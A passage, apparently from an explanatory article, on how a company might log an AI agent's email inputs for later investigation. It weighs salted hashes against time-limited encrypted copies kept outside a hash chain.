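The company could instead log a hash of each email and leave the text in the mail system. Investigators could later confirm which version the agent had read, but they couldn't re-run the decision if someone had deleted the email. A plain hash also does little to protect short or predictable text. Anyone who suspects that a field contains "yes" can hash that word and compare the result with the logged hash, so the software should add a secret random value before hashing.

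For payments and other consequential calls, the company could keep encrypted copies of the full context for a limited time and let only investigators open them. A 30-day limit could be too short. OpenAI needed up to 54 days to document the Medicare breach, so the evidence could have been deleted before anyone looked for it. The company should store the encrypted copies outside the hash chain and put only their hashes in it, so that it can delete Maria's old emails without breaking the chain.
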